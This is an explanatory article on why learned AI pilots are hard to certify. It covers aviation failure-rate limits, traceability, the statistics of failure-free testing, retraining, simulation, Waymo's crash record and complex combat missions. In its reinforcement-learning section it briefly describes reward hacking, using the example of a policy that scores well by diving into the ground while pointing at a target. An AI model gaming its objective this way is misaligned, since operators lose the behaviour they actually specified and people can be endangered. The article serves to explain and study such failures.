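# The trade-off between capability and dependability in AI pilots

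## AI pilots and what it takes to certify one

An AI pilot is software that flies an aircraft, or makes its tactical decisions, with at least part of its behaviour learned instead of programmed. Ordinary airliner autopilots have long been able to hold a height, follow a route and, at suitably equipped airports, land, but they use rules that engineers wrote. Engineers produce an AI pilot's learned behaviour by training a model, usually a neural network, which is a large formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights.

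That difference matters because aviation authorities don't judge software only by how well it flies. Civil certification developed around written rules, and much of the evidence it requires is about how developers turned those rules into code.

### Conventional and learned control

The designers of a conventional autopilot begin with requirements for cruise, such as holding the selected altitude to within a stated margin and never banking more than 30 degrees. They then choose and program a control law, often a short equation that turns the difference between selected and measured altitude into a movement of the elevator. If the nose goes up, anyone can look at the equation to find out why.

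The human crew is part of the design too. In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report for NASA, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) at Honeywell and SRI International describe traditional automation as fairly simple systems with well-defined jobs, which human pilots coordinate to fly the aircraft. When an autopilot meets conditions beyond its certified capability, such as too many sensors disagreeing, it disconnects, and the safety assessment largely assumes that handing control to the crew is safe. They cite Air France flight 447, in which ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes in 2009, to show how unreliable that assumption can be.

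Like the control law, a learned controller, or policy, turns sensor readings into control commands or manoeuvre choices. Instead of writing the rule for this themselves, the designers supply an objective and either recorded data or a simulator, and a training algorithm searches for network weights that score well. The network can be trained to copy human pilots, or it can learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning.

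Suppose the task is to get behind another aircraft and stay there. Many times a second, a simulator gives the network the current state *s*: height, speed, attitude, the other aircraft's position. The network returns a probability for each available action *a*, written π(*a*|*s*), and the software picks one. The simulator then works out where both aircraft go next and awards a reward *r*, using a formula the designers wrote. It might pay a point for each second in position and take away a thousand for hitting the ground. The total that training tries to raise is

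G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for a little less.

The weights start out random, so the simulated aircraft mostly crashes. In one common family of methods, the algorithm then compares *G*, the total reward that followed each action, with *b*, the average total expected from that state, and changes the weights in proportion to (G − b) × ∇log π(*a*|*s*). The second factor is the direction in weight space that makes the chosen action more likely. If the expected total was 10 and a hard left turn led to 12, hard left turns in similar states become somewhat more likely; if the turn led to 7, they become less likely. After enough repetitions, crashes become rare and the pursuit starts to look competent. Engineers then typically freeze the weights and load the network onto an aircraft. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*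 (2026) reports that the Swedish manufacturer Saab trained its fighter agents over millions of simulated flight hours, scoring their actions against defined objectives.

The method has two weaknesses. The first is that the formula is a stand-in for what the designers want, and training will exploit any gap between the two, a problem known as reward hacking. If the formula rewards pointing at the target but ignores height, a policy that dives into the ground while pointing at the target scores well. The second is that trial and error can be dangerous. Alves and colleagues point out that common exploration methods try actions at random and do nothing to avoid the dangerous ones. This is the practical reason for training in a simulator, so the finished controller has had most or all of its experience there rather than in flight.

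### Capability, dependability and the conditions of use

Capability here means the range and difficulty of the missions a system can perform, and how well it performs them on average. Dependability means how far one can justifiably trust it not to fail in ways that matter, including in rare conditions. For example, a policy that wins 95% of its simulated dogfights but flies into the ground once in a thousand would be more capable but less dependable than one that wins 80% and has not hit the ground in a million. Reinforcement learning directly optimises the average score. A disaster that happens once in a million flights barely changes that average unless the designers penalise it very heavily, and even then the penalty has no effect unless the disaster occurs in training.

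Certification is an authority's formal finding, based on evidence, that an aircraft or system meets its safety requirements. A controller can be safe but uncertifiable if nobody can produce that evidence. In 1989 the crew of United flight 232 lost all hydraulic power and steered with the engines alone. A controller that could do this would be useful in such an emergency. Alves and colleagues write that an adaptive controller could attempt it, but that nobody could certify it as safe for the purpose.

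Any such finding covers a stated set of conditions, the operational design domain. For a landing system, it might specify daylight, a marked runway and crosswinds below 20 knots. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) explain in *ML meets aerospace*, a University of Stuttgart study of airborne AI certification, that a trained model's measured performance holds for the distribution of data behind the measurement, which may be narrower than the stated domain. If hardly any training flights had crosswinds above 12 knots, there is little evidence of how well the landing system performs between 12 and 20 knots.

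### How bad, and how often

Civil authorities start from the consequences of failure. Safety engineers list the ways each function of an aircraft could fail and grade each failure by its worst possible effect. For large transport aeroplanes in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *AC 25.1309-1B* sets out the grades and the permitted rates, which are lower for worse outcomes. Each grade also maps to a design assurance level, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect, as Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) explains.

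| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted average rate per flight hour | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1,000,000,000 or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10,000,000 or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
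| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million flight hours. At the permitted rate of one in a billion per flight hour, a given catastrophic failure condition would be expected to occur 0.09 times in the life of the fleet. This matches the FAA's verbal definition, a condition that nobody anticipates in the total operational life of all aeroplanes of the type. But the FAA treats such figures as a supplement to engineering judgement, and it separately requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure may be.

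The rates apply to failure conditions, and engineers can calculate them for hardware from how often parts break. Software doesn't wear out, but it can contain mistakes in requirements, design or implementation, which the FAA calls errors and distinguishes from failures. Developers address errors through development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct them. The assurance level sets how much of that work a developer must do. The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for it, counts 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B and 62 at level C. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) advises applicants to satisfy every objective for their level.

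A trained network fits neither treatment well. With frozen weights it will normally give the same answer to the same input, like other software, but its mistakes are scattered across possible inputs in a way that engineers can only describe statistically. Luettig and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a model recognise an object 98% of the time. Tests can confirm that figure, but someone still has to show that the failures in the other 2% are harmless and that the figure will hold for inputs outside the test set. Engineers could treat the network like hardware and enter its failure rate in the safety calculation, but Luettig and colleagues say that how to calculate that rate is an open research question.

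Duplication is the usual remedy for unreliable parts, but it helps less with neural networks. Two pumps from different makers seldom fail for the same reason at the same time, but this is much harder to argue for two networks. Alves and colleagues report that an image altered to fool one image-recognition network will often fool another with a different architecture and different training data.

### The traceability problem

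DO-178C and ARP4754, its companion for whole aircraft systems, depend on traceability, the ability to follow each requirement to the code and tests that satisfy it, and any piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it.

In a conventional autopilot, the chain for the 30-degree bank limit begins with a system requirement. The high-level software requirement is that the bank command must stay within the limit, and the low-level requirement specifies the variable and the values at which to cut it off. A line or two of code applies the limit, and a test inputs a demand for 45 degrees and checks that the output is 30. The reviewer also works upwards from the code. Code is suspect if no requirement explains it or if the requirement-based tests never run it. Developers check for untested code by measuring structural coverage, which in its strictest form means showing that every condition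 in every decision can by itself change the decision's outcome.

In a trained network, no line of code enforces the 30-degree bank limit. The designers may have put a penalty for steep banks into the reward, and the policy may have kept within 30 degrees on every simulated flight so far. But whatever keeps the aircraft from banking further is spread across the weights, mixed up with everything else the network does. Luettig and colleagues find that developers can trace a requirement as far as the data and the performance targets, with the dataset standing in for the low-level requirements. The trace does not extend to the network's actual behaviour.

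Working upwards from the code also fails. The code that runs a network is mostly multiplication and addition, and a handful of inputs will exercise nearly all of it. Alves and colleagues observe that a developer could therefore report full structural coverage and still know very little about whether the weights encode the right behaviour. Studies that Luettig and colleagues cite found that counting activated neurons instead of lines of code does not cover behaviour in the same way.

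Their own test case shows how this goes wrong even in a tiny network. They trained it to tell the colour of an LED from its electrical response, for use in cabin and emergency lighting, the latter at level A. The data came from 20 LEDs in each of four colours, measured 20 times each, and the network classified all of it correctly. When they connected motors or left sockets empty, the network still named an LED colour every time, mostly with a reported confidence of 100%. On artificially aged LEDs it was right 83.3% of the time. A second network, added to flag unfamiliar inputs, caught the motors but missed a different type of green LED that behaved electrically like a blue one. No requirement specified that the network should classify motors as LEDs, and no reviewer could have found this behaviour by reading the weights. An LED classifier is very different from an AI pilot, but a pilot network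 has far more situations in which it can be wrong with high confidence.

Software without traceability is not necessarily unsafe, because traceability is only indirect evidence of safety. Alves and colleagues concede that current practice has produced safe aircraft without anyone really understanding which parts of the practice make them safe. Aviation also accepts some statistical requirements already. Luettig and colleagues note that satellite navigation equipment for some uses has to be accurate to 0.124 nautical miles 95% of the time. The requirement is statistical because nobody controls the conditions that disturb the signal. Other kinds of evidence might therefore be able to replace traceability. Standards bodies have been looking for them since at least 2021, when SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* reviewed whether existing standards suit machine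 learning, and regulators are still writing the rules.

### What was flying in late 2026, and the claim to examine

AI pilots are flying despite this. Halldale reported in November 2026 that Saab's agents had flown a Gripen E fighter in beyond-visual-range combat trials. They belong to a family trained for a variety of air combat tasks, according to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026). In July DARPA (2026), the US defence research agency, announced flights of a converted F-16 under AI control, with a pilot aboard who can take over by flipping a switch. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the X-62A, an older F-16 testbed, made 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight April flights using live infrared data. Shield AI says its Hivemind software flew several of the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed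 jets meant to accompany crewed fighters, in formation on 26 October, according to Comoglio (2026) in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*. Formation flying can be programmed as well as learned, so this flight is weaker evidence of learned control than the others. Four Collaborative Combat Aircraft have since entered their largest evaluations to date, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*.

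These are all military trials. In 2024, Luettig and colleagues found no AI components in commercial aircraft, even in the entertainment system. That contrast fits a common claim in this field that learned controllers are harder to certify for harder missions, and that developers therefore move towards work where an occasional poor decision does little harm.

The claim combines a technical statement with one about how people respond, and the second could be true without the first. Developers might prefer forgiving tasks because those tasks pay, or because an air force asked for them. The claim also involves both criticality (how much harm a failure does) and the complexity of the AI method, which are easy to confuse. Luettig and colleagues plotted published aerospace applications of AI on these two axes. Criticality determines how much evidence a developer needs, and complexity makes that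 evidence harder to get. They call uses that are low on both "low-hanging fruit", but warn that certification costs may cancel out the business value. They would try new assurance methods first on complex uses that can do little harm. A hard mission is therefore not necessarily a dangerous one, and the trade-off should take full effect only when a mission is both.

It is less clear whether the trade-off is permanent. *Science of Safe AI*, the 2025 report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists shortcomings of the available tools: testing provides no formal guarantee, mathematical proof scales badly to large systems, and a monitor in operation often has no independent source for the right answer. Better methods will loosen the trade-off if these shortcomings exist because current methods are young, but will help only to a limited extent if they come from the number of situations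 a combat pilot or an airline captain can meet.

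## How much failure-free flying a reliability claim needs

Testing can put an upper limit on how often an AI pilot fails, but it cannot show that the pilot will never fail. The lower that limit has to be, the more testing it takes, and the strictest aviation limits would take far more than is feasible.

### The rule of three

Suppose an AI pilot fails at a constant average rate of λ per flight hour, and that a failure in one hour makes a failure in the next neither more nor less likely. Its chance of flying T hours without failing is

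P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−λT)

If the AI pilot flies T hours without failing, a high failure rate λ becomes hard to believe. If λ were 3/T, the probability of flying that long without a failure would be e⁻³, or about 5%, and it would be lower at any higher rate. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that λ is below 3/T.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, which would also depend on what the assessors knew before the test.

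If the failure rate is measured per mission instead of per hour, the chance of flying n missions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of failure on each mission. For p = 1%, that chance first drops below 5% at n = 299.

| Claimed limit | Test with no failures | Test with one failure | Time for the test with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 per hour | 3 billion hours | 4.74 billion hours | 1,000 years for 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year |
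| 1 in 100,000 per hour | 300,000 hours | 474,000 hours | 1 year for 100 such aircraft |
| 1 in 100 missions | 299 missions | 473 missions | 30 weeks at ten missions a week |

The top and middle rows are the civil limits for catastrophic and major failure conditions, respectively. Flight tests of AI pilots have not come close to demonstrating either. Even if all 27 of the X-62A's AI-controlled intercepts in April 2026 had gone perfectly, they would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate for such intercepts is below about one in ten.

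A controller also has to be much better than the limit to have a fair chance of passing. One that fails on 1 mission in 1,000 fails a tenth as often as the 1-in-100 limit allows, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 missions.

Real flights don't fully meet these assumptions. Ten flights on the same calm afternoon are weaker evidence than ten flights in different weather. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a 2022 paper, finds that doubt about whether tests are independent eventually undermines the confidence gained from failure-free operation. A very long run without failures is also what one would expect from a system whose successes come in long streaks.

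The records can also be misleading. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a driverless car's safety monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor's failures are logged without recording whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, even a deliberately cautious analysis can be dangerously optimistic. The paper also points out that an intervention changes what happens next, so a safe outcome after braking does not show that the car needed to brake. Test flights with a safety pilot, a human who can take control from the AI pilot, have the same problem because once the human takes over, nobody can observe whether the AI pilot would have recovered.

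### Why testing alone cannot certify life-critical software

The problem is much older than learned controllers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center assumed a requirement of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, or an average of one failure in 10 billion hours. They calculated that the expected time to see one failure would be 1.14 million years when testing a single copy of the system, and still 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

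One way to shorten the wait is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. A controller that reads ten inputs a second would need a chance of about 3 in 10¹⁵. If the trend continued, the program would reach that level after 23 repairs, but finding the twenty-third fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

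Another option is to test faster than real time. This works for systems that seldom have to act. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so those tests would take at least as long as real flying. Someone or something also has to check whether each answer was right.

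Redundancy looks more promising. Suppose three teams each write a program to the same specification, the programs run once a second, and the aircraft follows the majority. The system then fails only when at least two programs are wrong together. If each program is wrong once in a million runs, independently of the others, the chance of this is

P(system fails on one run) ≈ 3p² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

or about 1 in 100 million per hour. About five weeks of clean running would be enough to support the one-in-a-million figure for each program, and multiplication would do the rest.

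But if the programs tend to go wrong on the same inputs, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. Independence is no safer to assume for neural networks, because the same altered image can fool networks of different designs.

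Showing by direct measurement that shared failures are rare enough takes the same billions of hours. The system fails whenever two of its three programs fail together, so a system that meets a one-in-a-billion limit must have shared failures at least that rare. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no shared failure, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

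Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a parallel argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian statistics, in which assessors begin with a degree of belief and update it as results come in. Suppose they begin by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After T failure-free hours, the probability of surviving another t hours is

P(no failure in the next t hours) = T / (T + t)

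So after 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of flying another 1,000 without failure is only one half. To bring the chance of failure over the next ten hours down to one in a billion, the system must already have flown about 10 billion hours without failure, the same figure that Butler and Finelli reached by a different method. Littlewood and Strigini added that anyone who finishes a feasible test with great confidence in such a low failure rate must have started with nearly all of that confidence.

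Butler and Finelli saw two options, relaxing the requirement or no longer trying to establish the required reliability by experiment, and liked neither. Civil aviation chose the second for its most critical software and relies on development assurance instead. But Zhao and colleagues note that machine learning rules out most established assurance methods, which makes operational testing more important. Developers of AI pilots therefore depend more on testing at the level of reliability where testing is weakest, which gives them a reason to prefer work with a looser requirement.

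### Giving credit for what is known beforehand

The rule of three leaves out everything the assessors knew before the test. Bayesian methods can use that knowledge, but they normally require a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors could defend their choice of one, and when a test produces few or no failures, an arbitrary prior can largely determine the answer.

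Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessors state only something they can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that the rate is no higher than our engineering goal". Countless distributions fit that statement, and the method picks whichever gives the least confidence in the final claim. If there are no failures, the least favourable one puts the 90% exactly at the goal and the remaining 10% just above the claimed limit. The odds that the claim is true are then at least

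θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

where θ is the prior confidence, ε the goal, p the claimed limit and n the number of failure-free miles or hours.

Zhao and colleagues work this through for driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the classical method, a car must drive 275 million miles without a death to support the claim, at 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe. If the assessors were already 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer, it would need 69 million miles, because the test would only have to raise the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, a factor of about 2.1. If they were only 10% confident beforehand, it would need 476 million miles, well above the classical figure.

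The 90% confidence needs evidence of its own, and Zhao and colleagues suggest getting it from simple safety subsystems without learned parts, which engineers can verify in the usual way. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 guide, also states that the method could make testing feasible if confidence is already relatively high. Even then, testing to the strictest aviation limit remains infeasible. With a one-in-a-billion limit and 90% confidence that the system meets a goal 100 times lower, the formula gives about 755 million hours instead of 3 billion, which would take the fleet of 1,000 aircraft about 250 years. The method is more useful for looser limits. For a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 miles, which might suit farm or industrial vehicles in restricted areas, Zhao and colleagues calculate that strong prior confidence reduces the test to under 1,000 miles, while the classical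 method requires two to three times as many.

The saving also disappears once failures occur. For a limit of about 4 deaths per billion miles and one death during the test, Zhao and colleagues put the classical requirement at 243 million miles and the conservative Bayesian one at 3.88 billion, even with 90% prior confidence. The least favourable distribution now puts that 90% on a car that kills someone once in 10¹⁵ miles, the lowest rate the assessors thought physically possible. Such a car would almost never kill anyone during the test, so a single death is very strong evidence against the favourable belief.

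### Why retraining restarts the count

All these calculations assume that the software stays the same. In a conventional program, an engineer can change one function and argue from the code that the others are unaffected. Retraining a network can alter every weight, including those behind manoeuvres it already flew well, so failure-free hours flown before retraining are, strictly, evidence only of the old controller's reliability.

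Zhao and colleagues calculate how far an old version's record can support a reliability claim about a new one. Suppose version A has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If engineers are 99% confident that version B is no worse, B needs about 19 million miles of its own without a death. If they are only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, which is more than A needed with no earlier record. This is because the cautious calculation has to allow a 20% chance that B is worse, and more driving by A can't reduce that chance. The assessors would then do better to set aside A's record and start again, provided they had the same 90% prior confidence in B that they had in A.

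Retraining creates a trade-off between capability and dependability during development. Developers retrain a learned controller to improve it and to correct failures found in testing, but each round discards the evidence gathered on earlier versions. Suppose 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year and the developers retrain every month. Each version then accumulates at most 25,000 hours, which can support a limit of about 1 failure in 8,000 hours. Freezing the weights lets the evidence accumulate but leaves known weaknesses uncorrected.

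Moving an unchanged vehicle to a new setting causes a milder version of the problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, an August 2026 paper, considers the case where assessors believe the vehicle will do no worse in the new setting. The vehicle's old record helps support a reliability claim there, but beyond a certain point more of it adds little. The paper's framework does not yet cover software updates.

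### When simulated hours count

Butler and Finelli's objection to accelerated testing is weaker than it once was. A simulator running 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 1,000 machines would produce 3 billion simulated flight hours in about four months. Developers could repeat this after every retraining.

Simulated hours measure only how often the controller fails in the simulator. If engineers think there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out some condition that would make the aircraft crash too often, no number of failure-free simulated flights can make them more than 99% confident in the aircraft. Zhao and colleagues therefore let failure-free simulation raise the prior confidence, θ, but do not add simulated miles to n. By the time they wrote, Waymo, the driverless taxi company, had simulated more than 10 billion miles, compared with 20 million driven on real roads.

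Simulation can provide stronger evidence when the question is narrower. Suppose records from real aircraft indicate that engines fail once in 100,000 hours. Engineers can simulate an engine failure on every run instead of waiting for one. If the controller lands safely in all of 299 varied runs, they can say with 95% confidence that it mishandles fewer than 1 in 100 engine failures, so these failures should cause a crash less than once in 10 million hours. This conclusion holds only if the simulated failures resemble real ones in kind and frequency, and it doesn't cover hazards the engineers didn't think to simulate. Salako and Muhammad similarly write that methods focused on rare, dangerous situations typically depend on validated models or detailed data.

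### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars use learned components to drive in cities, which is a complex task. If complexity alone prevented good evidence of dependability, we would expect to find none for these cars.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. At the human rate, the cars would have had about 1,020 injury crashes, but they had about 180, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance.

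Waymo takes its own cars' crash data from the reports that operators must file with the federal road safety regulator. It takes the human rates from police records for the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury count to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police.

A company's assessment of its own product needs an outside check. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) checked Waymo's safety record in *Rise of the machines*, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read the crash descriptions and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% below. The mileage figures came from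 Waymo, and the researchers acknowledge that their judgements were subjective. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate.

They also warn that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a car "safe", since the human average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. The result also doesn't extend to other companies, which publish little or no mileage. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. These objections limit how far the result generalises but don't overturn it, because two different methods found large reductions in the places where the cars actually drive.

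The evidence on deaths is more limited. Waymo's mileage is close to the 275 million miles that the classical method requires if nobody dies, but the company says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. It also pools data from all its software releases, because splitting the record would weaken the statistics, so the result describes a series of versions rather than the current one alone. Waymo uses a separate safety review to decide whether to release each version, and uses the crash record as a check afterwards.

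The comparison works because car crashes are common. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At an assumed 20 miles an hour, that is one every 13,000 hours, a rate between aviation's limits for minor and major failures. At the same speed, Waymo's whole record is about 13.6 million hours of driving. If a type of failure had never occurred in that time, the rule of three would give an upper bound on its rate of about 1 in 4.5 million hours. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is more than 200 times lower.

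Cars also let a developer gather evidence gradually. Teoh and colleagues report that Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. Salako and Muhammad describe a formal version of this approach, "confidence bootstrapping", which Bishop and colleagues developed. In this method, a small early deployment limits the risk, and each period of safe operation justifies a larger one. It works only if early failures are tolerable. A car in difficulty can often stop, and a crash at city speed usually kills nobody. An airliner cannot stop in the air, and a crash can kill everyone on board, so its developers would need most of their confidence before the first passenger flight.

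## How harder missions make learned control less dependable

The rule of three works for missions of any complexity, as long as the test flights are a fair sample of the real ones. Such a sample is more difficult to get for harder missions, because conditions vary more from flight to flight and an opponent can change them after the test.

The table arranges five missions from easiest to hardest by ordinary human judgement.

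| Mission | What the controller has to deal with | How an engineer can judge a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Holding attitude (keeping the nose and wings at chosen angles) | The aircraft's own motion and the air around it | Measure the error in degrees |
| Avoiding one aircraft | Another aircraft's position and motion | Measure the separation as they pass |
| One-against-one dogfight | An opponent who reacts | See who wins, perhaps minutes later |
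| Several aircraft beyond visual range, fighting by sensor and missile | Many aircraft and missiles, with gaps in the sensor data | Weigh losses against kills |
| A whole mission without contact | All of the above, plus fuel, weather and orders that may no longer fit the situation | Ask what the commander would have wanted |

Further down the table, missions involve more situations, the right action is harder to specify, small errors have longer to accumulate, and opponents look for weaknesses.

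### Situations multiply

Engineers can count the situations a controller might face by dividing each variable into ranges. Suppose the controller needs four variables to describe another aircraft, such as distance, bearing, relative height and closing speed. With 20 ranges for each variable, there are 20⁴, or 160,000, combinations. Each additional aircraft multiplies the total by 160,000.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to show that their tests cover the whole operational design domain, but its guidance doesn't settle how to measure coverage. *Science of Safe AI* also lists the lack of adequate coverage metrics as a weakness of testing. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the domain into cells and requiring at least one test in every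 cell that matters.

They try this on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its five variables are relative altitude (divided into 100 ranges), the vertical speeds of both aircraft (32 ranges each), the time until the aircraft are closest (60 one-second ranges) and the previous advice (nine options). The possible combinations make 55,296,000 cells.

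In their scenarios the other aircraft always flew level, so they dropped its vertical speed. They also dropped the previous advice because they wanted to test the geometry of the encounter. That left 192,000 cells, some of which could not lead to a near collision. The aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet a minute, and a near collision means passing within 100 feet vertically. With τ seconds left, the largest height difference that still matters is therefore

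h_max(τ) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 53.3 ft/s × τ)

With ten seconds left, for example, the aircraft can't collide if they are more than about 630 feet apart in height. After removing the cells where a collision was impossible and those where the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, Stefani and colleagues had 76,416 left. They checked 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, which covered only 2,001 of these cells, or 2.6%. Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, but the result shows that a large dataset can cover very little of a domain. Engineers can also use the method to list the empty cells and write new scenarios to fill them.

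Most of the reduction came from leaving situations out. If the other aircraft can climb and descend, its 32 ranges have to be included again. Leaving out aircraft that are moving apart is also risky, because a faulty system might advise the pilot to turn back towards the other aircraft, and a test should look for that kind of mistake. Stefani and colleagues also stress that a test in a cell doesn't show that the system behaves correctly throughout it, so full coverage is necessary but not sufficient.

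A computer that runs 1,000 tests a second could fill all 76,416 cells in under two minutes. Adding one aircraft, described by four variables with 20 possible values each, would increase the time to 141 days, and adding a second would increase it to about 62,000 years.

These figures somewhat overstate the difficulty. A controller that copes with an aircraft 500 feet above will probably cope with one 530 feet above, and distant aircraft often don't matter. Designers can also restrict what the controller takes into account. In the simulated fights of *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the networks that steer each aircraft receive data only about that aircraft and its nearest enemy. Their input stays the same size however many aircraft join the fight, but they cannot react to the second-nearest enemy. A higher-level policy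 handles that by choosing which network flies the aircraft.

### The right action becomes harder to specify

When a network is learning to hold attitude, its reward can be the negative of the error in degrees. A dogfight has a clear winner, but a network that starts with random actions will hardly ever win, so it gets little to learn from. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight* (2024) names weak exploration as one of the main obstacles and has the network imitate expert data as well as learn by trial and error.

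Another remedy is to reward intermediate steps. *Coordinated Strategies* has separate networks for engaging, attacking and defending. The engaging network is rewarded for getting behind the enemy, and the defending network for keeping its distance. The attacking network gets a larger reward for a kill the closer it is to directly behind the enemy. These rules of thumb are sensible, but a network trained on them may follow them even in the occasional fight where an experienced pilot would do something else.

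With several aircraft, the designers also have to assign a score to each outcome. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) holds that an agent that destroys two opponents and then hits the boundary of the combat area should get a negative score. An air force might disagree if the lost aircraft was cheap and uncrewed, or agree strongly if the boundary represented a neutral country's border. The designers have to settle this in the reward before the mission begins. Participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop agreed that the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one context and a catastrophe in another. The problem is therefore worst on a long mission in which the context changes and the agent cannot consult anyone.

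It is often easier to say what must not happen than what should. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then look for control actions that would be unsafe to give, omit, mistime or hold for too long. Analysts can trace an unsafe action to a component in a conventional controller, but not in a neural network, which has no components that correspond to separate jobs.

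In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) train one network on the whole mission but test it separately on each phase, making conditions steadily worse until hazards appear. They then either restrict the conditions in which the network can be used or change its training, and repeat the analysis.

Their example is a simulated drone that carries a package through a forest and lands. They report results for the obstacle-avoidance phase, in which it has to get past a tree:

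| Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With three trees close together and no wind, the drone succeeded 90% of the time. But its flight paths showed a problem that the success rate did not reflect: even with one tree and no wind, it sometimes came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres.

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with winds up to 4.5 metres a second. Their results don't support that much confidence, because they ran the windless test only 20 times, and 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The drone had also broken its separation limit in the easiest case. They added training in stronger wind and a penalty for passing too close, but left the results for later work. The example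 is valuable because they located a weakness and suggested a specific remedy. They acknowledge that the method can miss rare failures and that it relies on experts to choose the phases and on the simulator being accurate.

### Errors accumulate

The formula for the probability of flying a series of missions without a failure also applies to the decisions within one mission, as long as errors are independent. If each decision has a 99.9% chance of success, a mission that requires 50 decisions has a 95% chance that all of them succeed, but one that requires 500 has only a 61% chance.

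Holding attitude is easy, even though it can take hundreds of thousands of decisions per flight, because most errors don't matter. If the controller moves the elevator slightly too far, it can correct this a tenth of a second later. If a controller recovers from nine errors in ten, only one decision in 10,000 does lasting harm, and the chance of getting through 500 decisions without such harm goes back up to 95%. The risk therefore depends on the number of decisions that the controller cannot take back, such as firing a missile or flying too far to return on the remaining fuel. Harder missions tend to have more of these.

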